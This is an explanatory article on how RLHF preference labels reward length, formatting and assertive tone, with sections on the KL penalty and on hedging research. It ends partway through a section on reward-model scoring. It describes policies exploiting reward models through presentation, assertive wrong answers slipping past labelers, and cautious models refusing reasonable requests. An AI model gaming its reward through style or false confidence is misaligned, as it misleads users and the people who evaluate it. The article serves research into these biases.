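# Length, hedging and formatting artifacts in human preference labels, and whether a KL penalty stops models exploiting them

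## What are preference labels, reward models and the KL penalty?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. A developer shows people two answers to the same prompt, records which one they prefer, and trains the model to give answers like the ones they chose. The method suits tasks where nobody can write a formula for a good answer. It became widely known in 2022, when OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT this way.

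When people judge answers, they can be swayed by length, bullet points, bold text and a confident or hedged tone, as well as by whether the answer is right or useful. A model trained on these judgments can therefore raise its score by changing only its presentation. Developers usually add a KL penalty to training, which lowers the model's reward as it drifts from its earlier behaviour. The penalty may not stop the model from gaining reward through presentation, because it measures how much the model's behaviour has changed, not the quality of its answers.

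*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic process into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow instructions by imitating good examples. They then collect people's preferences and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, they train the first model to produce answers that score well. The model being trained in this last step is called the policy, and a frozen copy of it from before the step is called the reference policy.

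### From two answers to a label

Suppose a model gives two answers to the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" Answer A correctly says, in two lines, that 91 is not prime because it is 7 times 13. Answer B fills a page with a heading, a bulleted check of whether 2, 3 or 5 divides 91, and an incorrect conclusion in bold that 91 is prime.

A labeler reads both answers and marks one as better. The resulting preference label records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. A labeler who does the multiplication will choose A, but one in a hurry might choose B, which looks more thorough. The record would have the same form in either case.

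This record captures very little of the labeler's thinking. Some interfaces let labelers rate how strong their preference is, and Lambert describes an early Anthropic project with an eight-point scale, but the developers still reduced each judgment to a choice of one answer before training the reward model. The record also leaves out the labeler's reasons. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, Zhao (2026) describes a labeler who chooses a cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label doesn't show how much the labeler valued caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers they would choose. The two answers may also both be wrong, because the labeler only has to pick the better one.

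Preference labels can come from sources other than people comparing answers for a developer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used three sets of labels. In the first, people judged 19,600 pairs of answers to open-ended questions. The second had 100,000 pairs from the technical forum StackExchange, and the answer with more upvotes counted as preferred. In the third, nobody judged the 40,000 pairs. A program generated the "preferred" and "rejected" answers by changing the prompt, for instance by adding an instruction to be unhelpful. Developers also use language models as labelers. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt for this, which includes an instruction not to let the length of the answers influence the verdict.

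### From labels to a score

The policy will produce many answers that no labeler has seen, so developers use a reward model to extend the labels to new text. The reward model is usually a copy of the instruction-following language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of a prompt and answer into one number, written r.

To connect that number to the labels, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B as

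P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the predicted share of labelers choosing A is 50%. It is 73% if A's score is higher by 1, 88% if it is higher by 2, and 27% if it is lower by 1.

Training adjusts the reward model so that its predictions fit the recorded choices. For each pair, the loss, which is the number that training reduces, is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower, which leads to a larger correction. The loss does not measure truth or usefulness, so the reward model can lower it by using any feature of the text that helps separate chosen answers from rejected ones, whether that feature is a correct factorisation or a row of bullet points.

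The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so, as Zhao shows, adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A high score by itself is therefore no evidence that an answer is good in absolute terms. Zhao also treats the single scale as a convenient approximation, since real labels reflect fatigue, ambiguous instructions and disagreement between labelers, and the Bradley-Terry model reduces all of that to one number and some noise.

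The reward model's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that score is meant to measure, which in the case of 91 is mostly correct arithmetic. Lambert says that even a nearly perfect reward model is at best correlated with how useful people find the finished model. Lambert's example is policies that learn to write long, confident answers, which score well but help no more than before. Exploitation means raising the proxy reward through a surface feature without a matching rise in the true reward. Over-optimisation means training so far that further gains in the proxy reward bring losses in the true reward.

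### Training the policy, and what the KL penalty charges for

In the last step the policy writes answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The standard objective is to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r] − β · KL(policy, reference policy).

E[r] is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its weight. (Some papers, Singhal and colleagues' among them, write λ.)

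KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Here, each answer the policy writes has a probability under the policy and a probability under the reference policy. The divergence is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose the reference policy opens half of its answers with a greeting, and the only effect of training is that the policy now always does. Every answer it gives is then twice as likely as before, so the divergence is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the reference policy had opened only one answer in a thousand with a greeting, the divergence would be log 1000, or 6.9 nats.

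The KL penalty is therefore small when the policy makes a common habit universal and large when it takes up a rare one, whether or not the habit is a good one. KL divergence is also asymmetric, because it averages over what the policy now writes. It grows large when the policy favours answers that the reference policy would hardly ever have given. Because of this asymmetry, the common name "distance" is only loosely accurate.

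The coefficient β sets how many points of reward the penalty subtracts for each nat of divergence. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 in their standard runs, so a one-point rise in the average score offsets 25 nats of divergence. At their high setting of 0.12, it offsets about 8. Reward models differ in how widely they spread their scores, so the same β can constrain the policy tightly with one reward model and loosely with another.

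Zhao gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. It also limits how far the policy can move to increase its reward. Without that limit, the policy can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems as of 2026 use the penalty. Developers often switch it off when they train models to reason, where a program can often check the final answer and no learned score is needed.

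For any given r and β, mathematicians can write down the policy that maximises the objective. It gives an answer y to a prompt x with probability proportional to

π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β),

where π_ref(y | x) is the probability of that answer under the reference policy. In words, the best policy takes the reference policy's habits and reweights them by score. An answer that scores one point above another gains on it by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A very large β leaves the policy almost where it started. As β shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the reference policy could have produced at all. The r in the formula is the proxy reward, so any premium that the reward model puts on bullet points goes into the exponent along with everything else.

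Developers approximate this optimum because no computer can list and reweight every possible answer. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm used in early RLHF systems, makes an answer's words more likely when the answer scores better than a separate model predicted. It also clips each update so that no single step changes the policy too much. Many small clipped steps can still move the policy far from the fixed reference policy, because clipping only compares the policy with its own recent state. The KL penalty compares it with the reference directly. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, drops the separate predicting model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average.

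Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy. If a policy is optimal for some reward, that reward equals β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO substitutes this implicit reward for r in the Bradley-Terry formula. It therefore fits the same labels as a reward model would, including any biases they contain.

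In best-of-n, the developer draws n answers, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one, without training the policy. This still shifts the answers users see away from the reference policy's usual ones, though Lambert notes that the divergence is much smaller than with PPO.

### When a feature counts as an artifact

An artifact is a surface feature that predicts the preference label without making the answer better at its task. Length doesn't always fit this definition, because a longer answer often contains more information. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate goal to the extent that it goes with informativeness. Lambert prints two answers to a question about sleeping better. One is a single sentence with three tips. The other has headings and lists, and adds advice on morning light, what to do when lying awake, and when to see a clinician.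 If labelers prefer the second answer, the reason may be the added advice and not the formatting.

The test is whether changing the feature changes the judgment while task success stays fixed. For the prompt about 91, one would write the correct factorisation twice, once as a plain sentence and once under a heading with bullets, and ask labelers to choose. Both versions would be correct and contain the same reasoning, so a consistent preference for the second would be a preference for the formatting. Two answers that differ in only one feature are called a counterfactual pair. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the idea in terms of causal inference, as the question of what the label would have been if someone had changed one characteristic of the answer and left the rest alone. Ordinary preference data seldom contain the answer, because labelers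 saw only the versions that the models happened to write.

The same feature can be an artifact for one prompt and part of the task for another. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing. The value of hedging also depends on the prompt. A medical answer should include a warning that the patient needs, but the same cautious tone adds nothing to the answer to 7 times 13. Format is open to some dispute too, since Lambert argues that the style in which an answer presents information is crucial to how people learn from it. Task success is easy to hold fixed when a question has a checkable answer. For open-ended advice, success depends on what one takes the task to be, so claims that a preference is "mere" bias deserve more suspicion.

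Artifacts are hardest to detect when they accompany real quality in the training data, which makes them confounders. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that if two features always occur together, no analysis of the labels can separate their effects. For example, the correct answer in every training pair might be bulleted and the wrong answer plain. One reward model gives 2 points for correctness and none for bullets, a second gives 2 points for bullets and none for correctness, and a third gives 1 point for each. All three score the chosen answer 2 points higher, so they predict the same 88% preference for it and have the same loss. But given a plain, correct answer A and a bulleted, wrong answer B, they predict an 88%, 12% and 50% chance, respectively, that a labeler will choose A.

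## Do people prefer longer and more formatted answers, and why?

People tend to prefer longer answers and answers with bold text or lists, though the tendency is modest in most datasets. Singhal and colleagues counted how often the answer labeled as preferred was the longer one in their three datasets, where chance would give 50%. It was the longer one in 55.7% of the WebGPT pairs, which people judged, 59.6% of the StackExchange pairs, where upvotes set the label, and 63.1% of the synthetic RLCD pairs. Nobody judged the synthetic pairs, so the last figure isn't evidence of what readers like.

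The gap in average length between preferred and rejected answers also varies by dataset. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Preferred answers averaged 192 words, 20% longer than the 160-word average for rejected ones. In the human preference data used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%.

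People also tend to prefer answers with more formatting. Zhang and colleagues found that the answers Arena voters preferred contained bold text, lists and exclamation marks more often than the ones they rejected. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection of several preference datasets that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers had list-style formatting, labelers chose it 65.5% of the time.

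These counts leave everything else about the answers free to vary. A bulleted answer may also be longer, or come from a better model.

### Style control in public rankings

The operators of public rankings have tried to separate these influences, because they turn millions of votes into a league table of models and don't want a model to climb it on layout alone. LMSYS, the research group that ran Chatbot Arena, published the best-known method, called style control. It extends the Bradley-Terry model. Instead of predicting each vote only from the strengths of the two models, it adds a term for the difference in style between their answers:

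P(A wins) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ · d).

Here s is a model's strength, d is the difference in some feature such as length, and γ is the weight that best fits the votes. If longer answers win more often than the models' strengths would predict, γ is positive, and a model that owes some of its wins to long answers gets a lower s. LMSYS divided each difference by the sum of the two values, so 40 words against 20 counts as 0.33, and 520 against 500 counts as 0.02. It then rescaled the results to make the weights comparable.

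LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported weights for predicting human votes of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the weight for lists rose to 0.111 and the weight for bold text to 0.056. Much of the apparent preference for formatting was therefore a preference for longer answers, which tend to contain more formatting. Adjusting the rankings for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

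Other operators have since added features to the list. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and the answer's emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

The largest recent analysis of this kind, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), uses about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. It reconstructs what each voter could see when voting and estimates how much each feature changed the odds of winning. The table gives the change in odds for a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature, first with the feature on its own, then with all the formatting features together, and finally with length and measures of wording added.

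| Feature | On its own | With other formatting | With length and wording too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |

These are changes in odds, so they look larger than the corresponding changes in vote share. If two answers would otherwise split the votes evenly, a 19% rise in the odds gives the answer with more bold text 54.3% of them, and an 11% rise gives it 52.6%. Most of the estimates shrink from left to right because the features occur together, so the estimate for a feature tested alone includes some of the others' effects. By the last column, the effect of lists is too small to distinguish from zero. Variety of vocabulary had the largest effect, at 16.8%, although a voter has to read an answer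 to notice it.

Length has the largest effect in the LMSYS figures, while bold text has a larger effect than length in the French ones. The two analyses scale differences differently, so the sizes are not comparable, but the change of order may be real. Length mattered much more in French comparisons with short answers (+44.6%) than in those with long ones (+6.3%). The typical French answer was 691 tokens (words or pieces of words), considerably longer than the Arena answers that Zhang and colleagues counted. Perhaps readers want more from a short answer but little more from one that already fills a page.

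### Do model judges have the same tastes?

Many preference datasets now contain labels from GPT-4 or another model judge, so the labels may not reflect human preferences. According to Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 favors length, bold text, lists and a confident tone, as people do, but usually more strongly. It also favors emojis and links, which people don't. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark where GPT-4 picks the winner, winning answers averaged 325 words and losing ones 239, a gap of 36%, compared with 20% in the human votes. To isolate the effect of formatting, Zhang and colleagues took 200 answers with each feature, removed the feature, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the two versions. It chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76% of the time, counting ties as half.

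Small differences in length can be enough to sway model judges. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges compared different models' summaries of 200 news articles and other texts. The longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, although winning and losing summaries differed by only 13 or 14 words on average.

These results and the human votes come from different sets of answers, so they allow only a loose comparison between people and models. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, compared the two on the same answers. They took up to 5,000 Arena prompts, collected verdicts from six model judges, and tested which features of the answers helped predict the human vote once the model's verdict was known. Compared with each of the six judges, people gave more credit for length and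 less for bold text.

The result for bold text agrees with Zhang and colleagues. The result for length contradicts the usual view that model judges are the ones biased towards long answers. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict to method, since they looked at individual answers while earlier work compared averages for whole models. The findings are also partly compatible, because a model judge can favour longer answers but less strongly than people do. The differences between people and models may be confined to matters of taste, since Maia Polo and colleagues found no significant gap on technical prompts alone, though the sample was small.

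### Longer answers often contain more

The simplest explanation for why people prefer longer answers is that the extra words are useful. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a worked explanation makes an answer both longer and better. A regression that controls for length will attribute part of that improvement to style.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, turned this idea into a formal account. They split the quality that a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

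quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of content in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how much the text adds beyond what the prompt determines. On this account, people prefer longer answers only because they usually have more information mass.

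The experiments varied one part while trying to hold the other constant. GPT-4 answered the 805 AlpacaEval prompts under various instructions, then judged those answers against its ordinary ones, which have a 50% win rate by definition.

- To add length without information, Hu and colleagues pasted the same answer three times over. Its win rate fell below 50%.
- To lower desirability, they asked for answers that were biased, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated detail, with about the same information mass as the originals. All of these lost heavily.
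- To vary information mass, they asked for concise or detailed answers. The detailed ones beat the ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones beat the concise ones.

An instruction that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

The pasted answers are good evidence that GPT-4 does not judge by length alone, but the rest of the account is weaker. Hu and colleagues assume that the two parts add together, without testing other ways of combining them. Entropy measures how much information an answer contains, not how much of it the reader needs. The judge was also a model throughout, and its choices can differ from people's. In one of the paper's examples, about whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 chose the wordier answer and people chose the concise one.

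Bharadwaj and colleagues tested human preferences with counterfactual pairs of answers for five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For length, a language model padded a concise answer with redundant phrases. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided. Averaged over the five features, answers with more of the feature were slightly less likely to win (a correlation of −0.12). This average doesn't isolate the effect of length, but it doesn't support the idea that people reward any kind of filler.

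### Length and layout as quick cues

Checking an answer can be slow, but its length and layout are visible at once. A labeler who lacks the time or knowledge to check the content may take length as a sign of thoroughness and bold headings as a sign of order. *compar:IA* (2026), the operators' description of the French arena, notes that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting.

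In the most direct test, *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers to 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality, set by asking for more or less depth, precision and nuance. Practising lawyers then compared pairs of answers. They chose the answer written at the higher level 66.9% of the time, but it was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so either quality or length could explain their preference.

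To separate the two, the researchers kept each "excellent" answer and had the model lengthen the weaker one until it was longer by about the original gap. For example, if the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these altered pairs. They chose the excellent answer in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% for the same pairs before the rewrite.

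Yang and colleagues estimate the role of length with a simple model. Suppose the excellent answer gains Q percentage points from its other merits, and that length adds L points when it is the longer answer and takes away L points when it is the shorter one. Then

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3
after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length goes with about 66% of the excellent answer's original advantage over chance, though the sample is small and the 95% interval runs from roughly 44% to 94%. Nor is L a pure measure of bias. The model may have filled the longer versions with useful analysis, in which case the lawyers had good reason to change their minds.

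The original comparisons also fit the idea of length as a quick cue, because a bigger gap in length did not make the longer answer more popular. The lawyers chose the higher-level answer in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest gaps (under about 340 words) and 65.7% of the pairs with the largest (over 960). They seem to have responded to which answer was longer, not to how much longer it was. If the content of the extra words had persuaded them, 1,000 extra words should probably have had more effect than 200.

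*Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. A short answer looks incomplete right away, but readers have to know or look up the facts to catch a false one.

If layout is mainly a cue, it should matter less once people have seen more of what each model writes. The French votes fit this. With the other features held constant, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by 15.8% when the visitor voted after a single exchange, but by only 3.1% after a longer conversation. The effect of length fell much less, from 10.9% to 7.7%. But visitors chose whether to continue the conversation, so the two groups may differ in other ways.

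Speech offers another comparison because listeners cannot see an answer's length at a glance. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected ratings from 94 people who either read the responses or heard them. Longer responses got higher ratings in both groups. The effect was stronger for text (a coefficient of 4.92, against 3.52 for audio), though the difference was only just significant. Seeing an answer's length may therefore add to its appeal, but it can't fully explain why people prefer longer answers.

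### One overall verdict instead of separate scores

Part of the preference may come from the question labelers answer. In most labeling tasks, labelers choose which answer is better overall and decide for themselves how much accuracy, completeness and presentation should count. Labelers who have to score accuracy separately must at least think about it.

Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored each answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the answer with the higher average score was labelled as preferred. Preferred answers were 13% longer than rejected ones, compared with 36% longer on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 gave a single verdict. The two datasets also differ in their prompts and answers, so GPT-4's instructions may not explain the whole difference.

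Evidence is mixed on whether people judge answers differently when they score specific criteria instead of giving an overall verdict. *Style Over Substance* proposed rating each quality separately, which improved model judges' ratings, especially on factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to crowd workers' ratings. In the study by Yang and colleagues, lawyers gave overall verdicts and also scored answers against detailed checklists that legal experts had written for each task. The higher-level answer, nearly always the longer one, won 66.9% of comparisons by overall verdict but only 54.2% by checklist score.

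The checklists weakened the link with length, but they also made it harder to recover the quality ranking the researchers had intended. They took longer as well, with a median of 4.7 minutes per answer against 1.9 minutes per overall comparison. Yang and colleagues suggest that overall verdicts may be faster partly because lawyers fall back on shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer, and that experienced lawyers recognise good work in ways a checklist misses. They cannot tell from their data how much each contributes.

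### Who is asking, and for what purpose

Labelers also want different things. When people judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, as in the public arenas, their purposes affect both the answers they see and the ones they like. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get long answers full of technical terms, and prefer such answers because of their work. A reward model trained on their votes might give long technical answers high scores for everyone, including lay users who would rather have a plain paragraph. Developers could avoid part of the problem by assigning prompts to labelers at random, or by recording who each labeler is and adjusting for it. The French dataset has no user identifiers, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not make that adjustment.

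The estimated link between bold text and winning varied by subject and task. Among subjects, it was strongest for politics and government (+63.7%) and weakest for education (+15.0%). Among tasks, it was strong for requests for advice (+38.9%), while the estimate for translation was negative but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Bold text plausibly helps someone weigh several options and does little for a translated paragraph. However, the estimates for smaller subject groups have wide margins of error, and Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the tasks with keyword rules they had not validated.

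Expertise does not seem to remove the preference for length. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had 3 to 35 years of experience (median 10), and those who returned for the follow-up still moved towards the longer answers.

### A real preference or an artifact?

People may have good reason to like detail and structure. Someone planning a trip may want all the options, and headings help them find the one that matters. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, highlighting and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they were learning. Those participants were studying teaching materials, not choosing between chatbot answers, but the result suggests that formatting can be useful to readers.

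People also seem to prefer structured answers when the content is much the same. In the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of cases. If both figures describe the same pairs, the human majority chose the list in roughly three-quarters of them or more. Their printed example turns a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list of the same three benefits. People might prefer the list because it is easier to read, and a developer could reasonably want a model to satisfy that preference.

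If style control removed only bias from the public rankings, the adjusted rankings should agree better with tests that have right answers. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven such benchmarks and found no improvement. The raw French ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The correlation was 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after also adjusting for length and wording. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. Models that used more formatting also tended to rank higher before the adjustment. Better models may write better-organised answers, in which case adjusting for formatting would remove some of the credit they deserve.

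More votes of the same kind won't show whether people prefer longer answers for their content or their presentation, because voters see both together. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) uses length and unique content as separate predictors of the label, where unique content is the share of one answer's meaning that the other does not cover. The correlation between the two was low enough for a regression to estimate the effect of each. If length still predicts the label when unique content is equal, extra content can't fully explain the preference for longer answers.

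LMSYS and Zilinskas and colleagues both call for randomised trials of presentation, which would be stronger evidence. In these trials, some voters would see an answer with formatting and others would see the same words without it. A consistent preference for the formatted version would still not show whether the formatting helps. Showing that requires measuring something other than votes, such as whether readers of each version can find the right option, follow the instructions or spot an error. If readers of the formatted version do better, the preference reflects something useful. If they do no better, and the preference fades when they have time to read both versions or learn which answer is correct, the formatting is acting as an artifact. The same test works for length, as long as someone checks whether the added text contains anything the reader can use.

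## Do people reward hedging or punish it?

A common account of RLHF is that labelers like hedged answers and so teach models to hedge. One early source is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. When the researchers asked the model what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result, listed several factors, and offered possibilities from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers suspected that the hedging came partly from their own instructions, which told labelers to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge, but they did not measure whether labelers did so.

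Most later measurements show the opposite. Labelers tend to rate answers lower for expressing doubt, and reward models do so even when the doubt is justified because the answer is wrong.

### Four kinds of caution

Some of the confusion arises because people use "hedging" to mean at least four things. The table gives an example of each in answer to the prompt "At what temperature does water boil?"

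| Kind of caution | Example |
|---|---|
| Expressed uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but I think it's 100 °C." |
| Informative qualification | "100 °C at sea level, but about 93 °C at 2,000 metres." |
| Vagueness | "That depends on a number of factors." |
| Refusal | "I can't help with that." |

Expressed uncertainty helps readers judge how far to trust an answer only if the model is wrong more often when it sounds unsure. An informative qualification makes the answer more accurate. A vague answer contains little that readers can check or use. A refusal gives no answer, which is right for some requests and a failure for others. The pumpkin answer expressed uncertainty and was also vague, so a labeler who liked it could have been responding to either quality.

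Researchers often detect hedges by searching for words such as "might" or "perhaps", but a word search cannot reliably separate performed hesitancy from a genuine signal of uncertainty. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) notes that earlier work does not make this distinction, and that the accuracy of hedge detection depends heavily on the subject area.

Single examples can mislead too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) includes a pair of answers from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbots, to a prompt asking who the president of South Africa is. The rejected answer is just "Jacob Zuma", which was out of date. The preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa, says this was true at the model's last update, and suggests checking a recent source. A count of hedges would treat this as a preference for hedging, but the person may have preferred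 the answer because it gave the right name.

Removing a hedge makes a statement sound confident rather than neutral. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how confident sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. A plain statement about where two people first met averaged 78, compared with 90 for a sentence that began "I'm positive". One with "If I recall correctly, it might have been" averaged 55.

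### Words of doubt in preference data

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four preference datasets for words of certainty, such as "I'm certain", and words of uncertainty, such as "maybe". Both were more common in rejected answers than in chosen ones. Words of certainty appeared in 2.95% of rejected answers and 2.72% of chosen ones, and words of uncertainty in 5.02% and 4.47%. The researchers had expected labelers to favour certainty.

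In pairwise comparisons, labelers chose plain answers 9% more often than answers with words of certainty. They chose answers with words of uncertainty 9% less often than plain answers and 8% less often than answers with words of certainty. Zhou and colleagues conclude that labelers are biased against uncertainty but not towards certainty. Their figures support a slightly weaker conclusion, because both kinds of wording did about equally badly against plain answers. The evidence for a penalty specific to uncertainty comes mainly from comparing the two kinds directly.

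These differences are small, and one of the four datasets was synthetic, so people did not supply all the labels. The counts also don't control for correctness, and a hedge can be a sign of error. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. A labeler who can't check the facts therefore has some reason to choose the unhedged answer, but it is a weak one, because 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Given a right answer and a wrong one picked at random, a labeler going by hedging alone would choose the right one only about 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

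Zhou and colleagues also took a reward model trained on these datasets by OpenAssistant, an open-source project, and used it to score responses to questions about capital cities. Plain responses averaged 4.03, those with words of certainty 0.82, and those with words of uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the last two predicts that the certain wording would be preferred about 94% of the time, a much stronger preference than any in the labels. However, the test responses were opening phrases such as "I think it's", which look little like the full answers that labelers compared, so the scores are better evidence of the bias's direction than of its size in ordinary use.

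Readers may still benefit from wording that labelers mark down. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people play a trivia game in which they could rely on an AI's answer or look it up. Participants saw only the start of each answer. They relied on 89% of the answers with words of certainty, 86% of the plain ones and 10% of those with words of uncertainty. Looking something up is a sensible response to a hedge, so this result doesn't show that participants disliked the hedges. In another version, with a new group of 25, the AI sounded certain when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. Participants learned to follow these signals and made the right choice 97% of the time.

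### Assertive answers and unnoticed errors

Labelers can also misjudge whether an answer is correct because of how confident it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this by giving five models hidden instructions about tone. One instruction was to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions.

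Crowdworkers saw the answers without the hidden instructions. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The second group was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

| Hidden instruction | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
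|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers and the researchers ranked the styles in opposite orders. Crowdworkers thought the assertive answers had the fewest errors, but the researchers found the most errors in them. Crowdworkers reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious answers but only 9% for assertive ones.

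The size of this effect is uncertain. If the 300 checked answers were spread evenly over the experiment's five instructions (two concerned complexity), each style had about 60, so a few answers could noticeably change its error rate. Hosking and colleagues also acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges. They noticed that the hidden instructions for caution tended to produce shorter answers with fewer factual claims, so errors in the assertive answers may have been harder to spot for reasons other than tone.

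The cautious answers also got the lowest ratings for overall quality. Across all the answers, quality ratings and perceived assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68, though people may have perceived good answers as more assertive rather than rated answers higher for being assertive.

Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates above, but the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. In an earlier part of the study, they used 900 other answers to estimate how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it by 0.95 points on the five-point scale, more than any other error, while a factual error lowered it by 0.35. Labelers may have missed many of the factual errors, but they clearly disliked refusals.

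### How reward models score an admission of doubt

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them recent and near the top of a public leaderboard. The fifth was the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used. They took questions with known answers on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, and worded each answer in two ways: "The answer is ..." and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is ...". This gives four types of answer, which they argue a competent reward model should rank as follows:

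r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

In words, correct answers should always beat wrong ones, and a hedge should cost a correct answer something but help a wrong one.

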